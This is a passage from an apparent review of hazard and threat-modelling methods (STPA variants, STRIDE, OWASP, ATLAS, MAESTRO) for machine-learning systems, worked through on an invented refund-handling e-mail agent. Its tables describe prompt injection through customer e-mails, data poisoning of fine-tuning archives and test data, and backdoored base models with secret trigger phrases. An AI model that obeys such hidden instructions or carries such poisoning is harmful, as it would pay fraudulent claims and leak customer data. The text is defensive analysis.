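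They made one change to the four types, replacing wrong duration with "too low" and "too high". This is reasonable because a risk score has a size but no duration. Leveson and Thomas would record a wrong size under the second type, so the change makes wrong sizes more prominent but adds nothing to the method.

They also drew the developers as controllers, with choices about data and training as their commands. Some of the entries are too broad to be much use. For example, the table links the choice of objective function, the quantity that training optimises, to every hazard on the list except a leaked score. It does not describe a situation in which the choice would be unsafe, so a developer cannot learn from it what to avoid.

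The second case, a facial recognition system for the police, has more informative entries. The analysis produced 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, all in loops around the development team. One command is to update the database of photographs. If the team does this too rarely, the faces become out of date, but doing it too often gives tampered or mislabelled photographs more chances to get in.

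Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams, three for each of their systems. The lead author did all three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. The information available varied a lot between cases. The sepsis warning analysis relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the warning's developers, while for the text-to-image tools the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

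Most of their adaptations are advice on how to fill in the standard steps. They found three broad kinds of loss: threats to safety, poor performance, and social harms such as loss of privacy. They also had to decide whether an AI system controls people or people control it, which depends on how an organisation uses it. If doctors can ignore the sepsis alarm, the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use it, the alarm constrains what they do and belongs above them in the diagram.

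The unsafe control actions fell into three groups. Some came from malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that releases too little. Some came from poor design decisions or misuse. For example, the team could train the sepsis warning on clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, so it might mostly warn doctors about patients they were already worried about. Others came from poor communication, such as developers receiving the wrong safety requirements. Testing the pump could reveal that it releases too little insulin, but there is no component to test for miscommunicated requirements.

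The fourth step needed no adaptation. In all three cases it identified missing feedback between teams, often because one group had built a data set long before another used it to train a model. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that control and feedback describe collaboration or social influence poorly, and that the analysis takes time and expertise. Hong and colleagues also call STPA labour-intensive. Neither Rismani and colleagues nor Jatho and colleagues ran a second method, so their cases show that STPA can produce plausible findings about ML but not that it finds more than other methods. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to a language-model tool that itself performs hazard analysis, has the same limitation.

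### DeepSTPA: adding the developers and the layers

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares standard STPA with a version made for ML. The ML version has a lot in common with HILLS, which Qi also led the work on. The paper begins with a survey, whose search found 144 papers, 31 of which combined STPA with learning systems. Road vehicles were the most common subject.

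The survey identified two gaps. Most of the papers analysed only the system in operation and left out its development, and all of them treated the ML model as a single block. Qi and colleagues argue that the root cause of an ML failure may lie in the training data, the training process or the model's architecture, where an analyst who looks only at operation won't find it.

Analysts leave out development more because of how they apply STPA than because of the method itself. Two of the 31 papers modeled the development process, as did Jatho and colleagues and Rismani and colleagues, without needing a new method. Leveson and Thomas explicitly include development processes among the ways to control a system. An analyst using standard STPA can add the developers to the diagram but may not think to do so.

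DeepSTPA adds two sets of loops to the control structure. In one set, which follows the stages of the ML pipeline, developers send commands to each stage and receive feedback from it. The other set is inside the model, where DeepSTPA treats the layers as separate parts that process information. DeepSTPA also divides the second type of unsafe control action into Wrong, Invalid, Incomplete and Perturbed, four of the five words that HILLS adds to HAZOP.

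The published comparison concerns automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted in time. In the version Qi and colleagues analysed, a neural network learned when to brake by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a program receives rewards for good actions. The network estimates each possible action's future reward, called its Q-value, and the system normally chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

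They give five unsafe control actions as examples:

| Number | Unsafe control action | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The developer designs an incomplete reward function | Preparing the training environment |
| UCA-2 | The developer chooses a wrong training setting | Training |
| UCA-3 | The braking component does not give the correct signal | Operation |
| UCA-4 | A layer looks at the image too coarsely and extracts too little information | Inside the network |
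| UCA-5 | The highest estimated Q-value differs from the true highest value | Inside the network |

Standard STPA easily identifies UCA-3. The other four came from the added loops. This is the closest the comparison comes to a count, but these are chosen examples, so the four-to-one ratio is weak evidence of how much the extension adds overall.

The new entries also seem less valuable on closer inspection. An unsafe control action is a command given in a particular situation, but UCA-5 is an estimation error and UCA-4 is a design fault. After finding UCA-3, an analyst using standard STPA would look for causes of the wrong signal, and the handbook's list of causes includes flaws in how the controller chooses commands. A specialist in reinforcement learning might well then trace the problem to the reward function. DeepSTPA makes this more likely by putting the reward function in the diagram,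 but part of the apparent gain comes from recording causes as unsafe control actions.

The remedies for UCA-5 are fairly generic, and none specifies a road situation in which the car might fail to brake. They include balancing exploration (trying new actions) against exploitation (repeating successful ones) and replaying past experiences during training. Both are standard techniques in this kind of learning, and the paper's description of the training stage already includes a buffer for replaying experiences.

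Qi and colleagues summarised the comparison with six ratings:

| Attribute | Standard STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partial | Comprehensive |
| Causes identified | Partial | Comprehensive |
| Kinds of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, ML model |
| Phase covered | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Complexity | Low | High |

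The paper concludes that DeepSTPA is more effective for learning systems but more complex and slower. The table doesn't show how many hazards each method found or how many hours each took, so a team couldn't use it to decide whether the extra findings are worth the extra work.

Qi and colleagues designed DeepSTPA, applied it and assigned the ratings themselves. Their baseline was an analysis from Sun, Li and Zio's published comparison of several safety methods. The control structure in that analysis covers a minimal braking system with sensors, a controller and actuators. The system Qi and colleagues analysed had a named learning algorithm and a whole development process. They call the result unsurprising because almost any method will produce more entries when the diagram has more in it.

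The analysts also differed, which alone could change the results. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI coding agent inside a company that develops AI. They expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw different control structures and list different hazards. In a fairer test of DeepSTPA, several teams would use each method, with the same description of the braking system and the same number of hours, and independent judges would decide which findings were valid.

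### UniSTPA and RL-STPA

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends STPA in the same two directions for end-to-end driving, in which developers train the parts of the driving software together. It analyses a system that drives a car on the motorway, with a human driver ready to take over. The control structure has five stages: gathering information about road scenes, preparing data, training, verification and deployment.

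Of the 14 representative unsafe control actions listed, 11 arise before deployment. During the first stage, for example, the developers may leave out how cars weave between lanes where a slip road joins the motorway. During training, they may reward fast cruising so strongly that the car merges less safely. After deployment, the system may not tell the driver to take over when conditions exceed what it can handle.

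Kou and colleagues' findings are more useful than the findings about layers in DeepSTPA. Both analyses look inside the model, but Kou and colleagues divide it by function into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. A finding such as "perception misses small debris on the road" points to a possible crash and to data that the team could collect. The approach requires a model with such modules, and a driving model trained as a single network would be harder to divide.

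Kou and colleagues write that an analysis of operation alone would have missed most of the 14. This is probably true, but they didn't carry out a standard STPA to check, and the handbook requires one to cover more than operation. Their comparison of methods describes standard STPA as suited to later phases of development, whereas Leveson and Thomas say analysts can start during the early concept stage and work most efficiently that way. Kou and colleagues also rate cost and time as high for both standard STPA and UniSTPA, while Qi and colleagues rate the cost of standard STPA as low in the DeepSTPA paper. Such ratings seem to depend mainly on which other methods are in the comparison.

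Neither extension does much to explain why a trained network gives a particular command. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues address this in *RL-STPA* (2026) by running tests in the fourth step instead of reasoning from the control structure. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning and divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They treated obstacle avoidance as a single command and found an example of each of the four types of unsafe command, then flew the drone past a tree 20 times in each of several conditions.

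The drone succeeded every time in still air and 95% of the time in a wind of 4.5 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues used the recorded flights to attribute most of the failures at 9 metres per second to the drone steering too weakly or too strongly. An analyst could have guessed that wind would be a problem but would have needed the tests to learn at what speed it becomes serious. The tests don't show what in the network causes the bad steering. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose more training in wind but do not report whether it helped.

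They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. Their own analysis gives reason to doubt this, because one of their hazards is the drone coming within 25 centimetres of an obstacle, and it did so even in still air, on flights they counted as successes. Under STPA, the drone was already in a hazardous state on those flights, even though it did not collide with anything.

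## STRIDE: six kinds of attack checked against a data-flow diagram

An analyst using STRIDE starts with the attacker, whereas one using STPA treats an attacker as one possible cause of an unsafe command. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced STRIDE at Microsoft more than 25 years ago. Its name combines the initials of six kinds of attack, and Beyer explains that each violates a property a secure system should have.

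| Category | Property violated | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone passes as another user or program |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes data or software without permission |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | Someone can deny having done something |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone obtains information they should not have |
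| Denial of service | Availability | Someone stops others from using the system |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone gains powers they should not have |

### From a diagram to a list of threats

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) divides the method into four steps. First, the analysts draw a data-flow diagram and write down their assumptions, such as whether the connections are encrypted. They then match each diagram element to the STRIDE categories that apply to it. Next, for each match, they go through a threat tree, a branching checklist of specific threats, and keep those that are possible under their assumptions. Finally, they document the threats in any format.

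The matching depends only on the type of element. Spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, and all six categories apply to processes. The e-mail agent has 3 outside parties, 4 processes, 3 data stores and 13 flows, so its analysts would have

$$3 \times 2 + 4 \times 6 + 3 \times 3 + 13 \times 3 = 78$$

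matches to consider. This is far fewer than the 364 combinations in the HAZOP example, but each match leads to a checklist, and the one for denial of service can have 20 entries.

Analysts also draw trust boundaries, which are lines on the diagram where the level of privilege changes. An e-mail from a customer crosses one when it reaches the company. Boundaries can shorten the analysis a lot. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), leave out any element that exchanges data only with others inside its own boundary, because they assume such elements are secure.

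The analyst can examine each element of the diagram separately (STRIDE-per-element) or examine a sender, a flow and a receiver together, such as a customer sending mail to the agent program (STRIDE-per-interaction). Jaal and Bahsi recommend STRIDE-per-element for small and medium systems and STRIDE-per-interaction for large ones.

Experiments have not shown that STRIDE clearly works better per element or per interaction. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, had teams drawn from 110 master's students analyse a home monitoring system. The per-element teams found 62% of the threats and the per-interaction teams 49%, with no significant difference in speed or in the share of reported threats that were correct. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students.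 This time the per-interaction teams were slightly faster and more accurate, but the differences were again not significant, and the replication did not measure how many threats each team missed.

### An e-mail and a ticket archive

A customer's e-mail reaches the language model through flows 4 and 7, and the ticket archive holds the tickets used for fine-tuning. The same three STRIDE categories apply to the flows and the archive. Each category can be interpreted in one way that applies to any software and in another that depends on machine learning.

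| Element | Category | Threat to any software | Threat that depends on ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail to language model | Tampering | Someone alters an e-mail on its way to the company | The e-mail hides instructions, which the model follows (prompt injection) |
| E-mail to language model | Information disclosure | Someone intercepts the e-mail | Hidden instructions make the model reveal the case notes in its reply |
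| E-mail to language model | Denial of service | A flood of e-mails overloads the agent program | A huge attachment leaves no room for the company's instructions |
| Ticket archive | Tampering | An intruder edits old replies | A fraudster sends e-mails that will teach the next version to pay bogus claims (data poisoning) |
| Ticket archive | Information disclosure | An intruder copies the archive | The fine-tuned model repeats a customer's address from an old ticket |
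| Ticket archive | Denial of service | An intruder deletes the archive | An intruder fills the archive with junk, so the next version learns little |

Prompt injection also fits elevation of privilege, which applies to the agent program and the language model because they are processes. A customer is allowed to ask for a refund but not to authorize one, and a successful injection lets the customer authorize it.

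The fraudster can carry out the poisoning attack without breaking in, by writing to the company like any other customer. The agent program then puts the closed cases in the archive through flow 13. An analyst who thinks of tampering as unauthorised access could secure the archive thoroughly and still miss this attack.

The position of the trust boundaries makes such a mistake more likely. If the analyst draws a single boundary around the company's software, the language model and the ticket archive exchange data only with other elements inside it. Under Jaal and Bahsi's rule, the analyst would then skip both, as well as flow 7, where the e-mail is combined with the company's instructions, and flow 13, where the e-mail becomes training data.

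Jaal and Bahsi avoid this problem in their diagram by drawing separate boundaries around data preparation, model development and operation. They treat the labelled data passed from preparation to development as untrusted, partly because different teams may handle it. Flow 7 is harder because its trusted and untrusted material are combined in one text. The analyst could draw the instructions and the e-mail as separate arrows, which would fit Microsoft's advice to treat all external inputs as untrusted and isolate them from system instructions. The diagram would then show the problem, but the model would still process both texts together.

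### Whether the categories suggest attacks on ML

ML attacks can be filed under STRIDE, but people don't always choose the same categories. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) applies STRIDE to four uses of language models. It assigns four categories to an e-mail containing a hidden instruction that an agent carries out: tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It assigns only the first three to a web page that manipulates a model in much the same way. Manipulated fine-tuning data also gets those three, whereas Jaal and Bahsi associate poisoning with tampering and spoofing. These differences probably do little harm once a threat is on the list. It matters more whether an analyst who had never heard of the attack would have thought of it.

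Adam Shostack, who led the design of one version of Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, doubted this in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a post on Shostack + Friends Blog. He was responding to Microsoft documents that included *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a supplement to the company's usual practice. One attack in the documents is perturbation, in which someone makes small changes to an input so that a model gets it wrong. In the example, noise added to an X-ray makes a normal scan look abnormal.

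According to the documents, this attack requires no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because the attacker would need permission to put the altered image back into the store of clinical images. Shostack also classed the alteration as tampering, one of STRIDE's six kinds of attack, but would not expect a STRIDE analysis to discover it unless the analysts had special training. This seems right, because an analyst considering tampering with an X-ray might think of someone swapping two patients' scans, but would need to know something about image classifiers to suspect that faint noise could have the same effect.

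Shostack was more optimistic about the diagram. One of Microsoft's questions was whether a team trains its model on data that users supply, and Shostack suggested that this could become an instruction to include the training data in the diagram. For the e-mail agent, this would mean drawing flow 13. Someone who had never heard of data poisoning could then see that customers' e-mails end up in the training data and wonder how a dishonest customer might exploit that. This may be the best argument that a generic method can find ML threats, although it depends on somebody drawing the flow.

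Others have adapted STRIDE to ML and report usable results. Jaal and Bahsi analysed a system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to support medical decisions. They found 18 threats to its ML parts. Ten were conventional, such as intercepting medical data, and eight were adversarial, meaning they target the model, its algorithm or its training data. When they considered tampering with the data sent to the model for a prediction, they identified the kind of attack Shostack expected analysts to miss.

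Their choice of symbols helped because they drew the store of trained models as a data store, to which tampering and information disclosure both apply. This led them to consider whether someone could replace or steal a model. They point out that an earlier study had drawn the whole model as an outside party, which rules out both categories. A company that rents its language model from a supplier could easily draw it as an outside party too.

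Jaal and Bahsi surveyed four experts, who agreed that the threats were relevant, though some wanted more on insiders and privilege escalation. However, Jaal and Bahsi had used published lists of attacks on ML during the analysis, so the eight adversarial threats don't show what they would have found with the six categories alone.

Moia and colleagues' results have the same limitation. They reviewed 198 publications on attacks and defences before applying STRIDE, so they already knew what to look for. They also rewrote the categories. Their description of tampering mentions training data, fine-tuning data and model inputs, which would remind an analyst to consider poisoning. But naming fine-tuning data makes the method ML-specific, like STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE.

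A better test would give STRIDE to security analysts who know little about ML attacks and count how many of those attacks they find using the original categories. They would probably find some attacks more easily than others. Elevation of privilege might lead an analyst to consider how a customer could get an undeserved refund from a chatbot, and anyone who has used one could guess that a cleverly worded request might work. Perturbation and poisoning are less obvious because they depend on how models learn.

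Shostack has since written a separate list of eight entries for the parts of a system that use a language model. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) notes that STRIDE "may not always respond" to the threats language models introduce, but still recommends it for the system as a whole. Some entries in the new list, such as hallucination (false or nonsensical output) and over-reliance on the model, can cause harm without an attacker.

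The ML-specific entry on training data adds detail that the word "tampering" does not convey. It cites research in which roughly 250 documents were enough to poison models of widely varying sizes. The number may be different for fine-tuning on support tickets, but it suggests that one persistent fraudster might be able to send the company enough e-mails to poison its model. Shostack, whose firm sells threat-modelling training, does not report a trial in which analysts using PHANTOM-B found more threats than analysts using STRIDE.

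### What students missed in ordinary software

Earlier studies of STRIDE on software without ML give some idea of how well people use its prompts. Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students analyse a digital publishing system over three years. In the first two years, ten teams spent an average of 25.1 person-hours each, about half of it writing up the threats. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones but overlooked 39. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of those that applied. Excluding the write-up, teams spent about 33 minutes on each correct threat.

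Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked if it was in the threat trees and applied to the system but was missing from the team's report. The students therefore missed most of the relevant entries on checklists they had been told to use. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. The team with the smallest diagram, which had seven elements, found 53 of 55 threats, though it also reported 15 incorrect ones. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Adding ML attacks to the trees would give analysts the missing knowledge but also lengthen the checklists.

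In the third year, four teams analysed a larger version of the system that included some security controls. They took about 74 hours each and found 31% of the threats.

Mbaka and Tuma's students were less accurate, with only 40% to 43% of their reported threats correct. But Mbaka and Tuma graded strictly. They marked a threat as incorrect if its description or assumption was missing, and one team had 63 incorrect threats. Students in both studies, and in Tuma and Scandariato's, found relatively few cases of repudiation or elevation of privilege. This is a concern for the e-mail agent, because elevation of privilege is probably the category most likely to lead an analyst to identify prompt injection.

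Professionals may do better than students, and the order of work also seems to matter. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that puts risk first, in two industrial case studies. Participants found threats at the same rate with both methods, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats.

There is also some doubt about how much the diagrams help. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students a list of real and invented threats. When the students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts, the data-flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they told real threats from invented ones, though they considered it more useful. The students only judged threats that somebody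 else had listed, so a data-flow diagram might still help analysts find threats, for example by showing them that customers' e-mails become training data.

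## Methods and threat catalogues built for machine learning

An analyst using STRIDE needs to know how attacks on ML work, because its six categories don't explain it. Security researchers have tried to supply this knowledge in three ways. Some compile catalogues of known threats to check a system against. Others keep a generic procedure, usually STRIDE, and rewrite its contents for ML. Others change the system model, replacing the data-flow diagram with layers or assets that most ML systems have in common. These approaches overlap. MAESTRO, for example, divides an AI agent into seven layers and catalogues threats for each one.

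### Catalogues of known threats

The American non-profit MITRE maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. It has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Each column is a tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage), and the entries under it are techniques for achieving it. The May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model, which may mean only sending it queries, and preparing an attack on it, for example by crafting a misleading input.

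ATLAS is growing quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a single project. An analyst using the May release is therefore probably already missing some entries.

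The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter. OWASP (2026), the open-source security community that publishes it, dated the current edition 3 August 2026 and announced it on 2 September. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten entries, starting with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, in that order. The table gives an example of each for the invented e-mail agent.

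| OWASP entry | Example for the e-mail agent |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A customer hides instructions in an attachment |
| Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Excessive agency | The agent can pay €100 without anyone's approval |
| Supply chain risks | The base model already has a hidden flaw when the company buys it |
| Data and model poisoning | A fraudster's e-mails teach the next version to pay bogus claims |
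| Unbounded consumption | Someone sends huge e-mails to run up the company's computing bill |
| Misinformation | The agent describes a returns policy that does not exist |
| Hidden context exposure | A reply reveals the company's instructions to the model |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | None, because the agent doesn't search for texts by similarity of meaning |
| Improper output handling | The agent program runs a tool call without checking the amount |

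Someone with no background in ML could probably fill in most of this table using OWASP's explanations. They would find data poisoning, which is easy to miss with STRIDE, and misinformation, which can cause harm without an attacker.

However, they probably wouldn't find the second refund for the lamp, which happened because nothing reported the first payment to the customer records. An analyst considering excessive agency might require approval for every refund, which could limit the loss, but the entry gives no reason to look for missing feedback. The list also omits the ticket archive that lacks a new product line. A catalogue's compilers can include only problems that somebody has already noticed, and they favour problems that many systems share.

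Catalogues also go out of date as attacks and systems change. Excessive agency was sixth in OWASP's 2025 edition and is now third. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published its list of 78 risks in a generic ML system, with a top ten, in 2020. That was before companies were connecting language models to payment tools, so an analyst using only this list would probably get little help with the refund command.

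Adding entries keeps a catalogue current but makes it longer. The students who overlooked most of the relevant entries in STRIDE's threat trees might do no better with a catalogue of 101 techniques. ATLAS now partly addresses this problem with a filter that separates well-established techniques from emerging ones. For example, it labels a technique "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works.

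### STRIDE-AI, from asset to threat

STRIDE-AI builds knowledge of ML into the analysis. The analyst lists the assets at each stage of the ML lifecycle, then considers how each asset can fail. Each failure threatens one or more security properties, and each property corresponds to a STRIDE category. The table shows four of the seven data assets that Mauri and Damiani describe.

| Asset | Lifecycle stage | How it can fail | Properties at risk | STRIDE threats |
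|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Learning | Someone deletes items, adds false ones or changes labels | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering |
| Validation data, for checking a model during training | Learning | An altered item raises the measured error and ends training too soon | Integrity, availability | Tampering, denial of service |
| Held-out test cases, for checking a model in use | Maintenance | Accuracy on these cases doesn't match what the business needs | Integrity, confidentiality, availability | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
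| Inferences, the model's outputs | Deployment, maintenance | The outputs contain little useful information | Authenticity, integrity, availability, authorisation | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

The step from property to threat is automatic, and most of the ML knowledge is in the failure modes. A security analyst may not know, for instance, that developers often stop training when the error on the validation data rises, which gives an attacker a way to cut training short. The redefined properties also help. Availability, for example, requires useful outputs, so a model that answers promptly but at random counts as unavailable. A later version of the method adds questions about each asset, such as what it must not do and how someone could misuse it.

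Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for a European renewable energy company. One of the system's nine assets is the stream of training data. Because the data is labelled, the analyst considers spoofing and tampering. An attacker could tamper with the stream by adding false readings or changing the labels on real ones. The devices that record the readings also sign them, which rules out false readings. But the company adds the labels afterwards on its own platform, so the signatures don't protect them, a finding specific enough for the company to act on.

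They then gave each threat five DREAD scores from 1 to 10 and averaged them. Tampering scored 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, and they class both as medium risk. The scores are subjective, so the difference is too small to mean much.

The complete analysis contains 26 pairings of an asset with a threat. None involves information disclosure, even though confidentiality is the property Mauri and Damiani define at greatest length. The method also requires more judgment than its tables suggest, so two analysts could easily use the same tables and identify different threats. For example, the general table doesn't include integrity among the properties for raw data, but the case study does.

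For the e-mail agent, STRIDE-AI has one clear advantage over a data-flow diagram because it treats the requirements as an asset that can fail. This might lead an analyst to question the refund policy that demands a printed receipt from online customers. STRIDE-AI helps less with prompt injection because it defines authorisation as allowing only authorised parties to send inputs to the model, and every customer is allowed to write to the company. Mauri and Damiani first published the method in 2021, and its tables need updating, as a catalogue does.

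### The other STRIDE-AI, and ASTRIDE

The name STRIDE-AI refers to two unrelated methods, one by Mauri and Damiani and the other published by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz in 2026. *ASTRIDE* misdescribes Mauri and Damiani's method in its survey of earlier work, treating their two papers as separate frameworks and crediting one of them to "Zhou et al."

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give each STRIDE category a meaning specific to AI. Tampering becomes poisoning data or models, information disclosure becomes model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers), and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. These meanings are easy to learn but narrower than the originals. An analyst who thinks of information disclosure as model inversion may forget that an intruder could copy customer records directly.

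Their test case, a chatbot that answers questions about a fictional company's products and takes in customers' e-mails, resembles the e-mail agent. They identified the e-mails as a likely route for prompt injection, then tried 50 attack prompts three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first and 15% of the time after they added defences. (Some of the results for individual types of attack must be rounded, because 85% of 30 attempts is not a whole number.) The drop is evidence that the defences worked on that chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence that the framework's steps for finding threats work, because prompt injection was already first on the OWASP list built into the framework.

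ASTRIDE adds a new category to the original six without narrowing them. The new category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. Its developers tested AI models that look for threats in a diagram, before and after fine-tuning them on about 1,200 computer-generated examples. One model found only prompt injection before fine-tuning, but also found poisoned context and unsafe use of tools afterwards. Both are named in the new category, so the model may mainly have learned to repeat the list.

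### MAESTRO on the e-mail agent

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, a threat modelling method for systems built from AI agents. The analyst sorts the system's parts into seven layers, goes through the threats listed for each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. The analyst then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences and keeps monitoring the system. Huang lists 50 threats within the layers and 5 across them.

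The table applies the layers to the e-mail agent. The last column lists threats missing from the STRIDE table in the previous section.

| Layer | Parts of the e-mail agent | Additional threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Language model | The base model has a backdoor, so a secret phrase makes it approve any refund |
| 2. Data operations | Ticket archive, customer records, case notes | A customer gets a false promise of a refund into the case notes, and the model relies on it later |
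| 3. Agent frameworks | Agent program | A software library used by the program contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers | An intruder uses the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency, which slows the agent down |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing, logs | A fraudster's tickets get into the test data as well as the training data, so the poisoned model passes |
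| 6. Security and compliance | None | If the company adds an AI fraud filter, attackers learn to evade it |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, approver, refund service | Someone poses as the refund agent and asks customers for their bank details |

Some of these threats are new only because the STRIDE table was incomplete. It covered customers' e-mails and the ticket archive but omitted the base model and the case notes, which are also on the data-flow diagram. A full STRIDE analysis would have considered tampering with both, although an analyst would still need to know that a model can contain a backdoor.

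MAESTRO's larger contribution is to draw attention to parts that the diagram leaves out. None of the 13 flows shows a server, a software library or a log, so an analyst who works through the diagram element by element will not examine them. The message from the fake refund agent never passes through the company's systems, so it would be missing even from a more detailed diagram of them. An analyst could add the servers and logs and continue with STRIDE.

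The most useful addition is probably the threat to the test data. Because the test tickets come from the same archive as the training data, a fraudster who has taught the model to pay a certain kind of bogus claim may also have corrupted the test data, so that it labels those payments as correct. Huang's entry on manipulated evaluation metrics directs the analyst to this problem. A fairly simple remedy is to write a set of test cases by hand and keep it out of the archive.

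Many of the other entries don't apply. All seven threats in layer 6 concern AI that a company uses as a security tool, which this company doesn't have. Several of the 13 in layer 7 concern marketplaces and registries where agents find one another. Surprisingly, no layer has an entry called prompt injection. Huang mentions it under conversational agents, in a separate section on types of agent. An analyst might still reach it through the entries on manipulated goals or misused tools.

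Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies* includes a similar system, an agent that handles expense claims. It adapts the case from OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies a list of threats to agents working together. The scenarios are invented, though plausible, so they can help an analyst think of threats but can't show which ones occur in practice.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for review in June, has ten layers instead of the original seven. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) describes the original seven but assigns threats to other layers, such as "Perception" and "Planning". These differences make it hard to compare two MAESTRO analyses by layer, whereas STRIDE's six categories have stayed the same.

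ADMIn (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) sorts attacks on AI software by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. For the e-mail agent, these would be the ticket archive, the language model and the customer's e-mail. The three categories are easy to remember, but none obviously covers the refund service, where the money is lost.

ThreatFinderAI starts from a diagram of the system's AI assets and uses attack graphs to show how an attacker could get from one asset to another. A graph for the e-mail agent might run from a fraudster's e-mail to the ticket archive, then to the next version of the model, then to a refund. STRIDE-per-element would split this route across several entries. MAESTRO's cross-layer step has a similar purpose. Huang's example is an attacker who breaks in through the servers and contaminates stored data, which corrupts the next model.

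### Whether generic methods can handle agents

People who propose these frameworks usually say that generic methods are inadequate for AI, or for agents in particular. They could check this by running a generic method on their own test case and recording what it missed.

| Framework paper | Test case | Reason given for needing a new method |
|---|---|---|
| Mauri and Damiani | Failure prediction for an energy company | Security properties need definitions specific to ML |
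| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Chatbot that takes in customers' e-mails | Traditional methods assume predictable software |
| *ASTRIDE* | Diagrams of AI agents | STRIDE has no category for attacks such as prompt injection |
| Huang | Short examples of types of agent | Six generic methods have gaps, according to a written review |

None of these papers reports such a run, so their claims about what generic methods miss rest on argument. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) comes closest to a trial. It describes a scanner that started with a variant of STRIDE and reportedly found more once MAESTRO was added. Huang also created MAESTRO, so an independent test would be more convincing.

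Analyses with MAESTRO give some reason to doubt the claim. Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, used it on a protocol that lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. They say that traditional methods often fall short for agents, but nine of the ten threats they list are familiar from ordinary web services, including forged identities, repeated requests, altered files and stolen login tokens. Only one depends on a language model. In that threat, an attacker hides instructions for other agents in the description an agent publishes of its skills.

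Zambare and colleagues call STRIDE inadequate because it treats a system as static. They attacked a network-monitoring agent in two ways, overloading it with replayed traffic and altering the log that serves as its memory. An analyst using STRIDE would look for both, as denial of service and tampering. Zambare and colleagues' review of earlier work mentions two groups that extended STRIDE to language-model applications and identified problems such as injection. One group, Gulen and colleagues, also studied AI as a service, in which customers rent a model over the internet, and warned of unauthorised access and manipulated results.

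*Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, makes a more specific objection. It argues that STRIDE breaks down because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an outside party all at once. An analyst who draws the agent as a process will already consider all six STRIDE categories, so this overlap matters less than it may seem. The main difficulty is deciding whom to trust. An agent that has read a malicious e-mail may act for the attacker while using the company's permissions, so the analyst should put a trust boundary between the agent and the refund service. Bishop Fox recommends using both STRIDE and MAESTRO and treating agents as potential insider threats.

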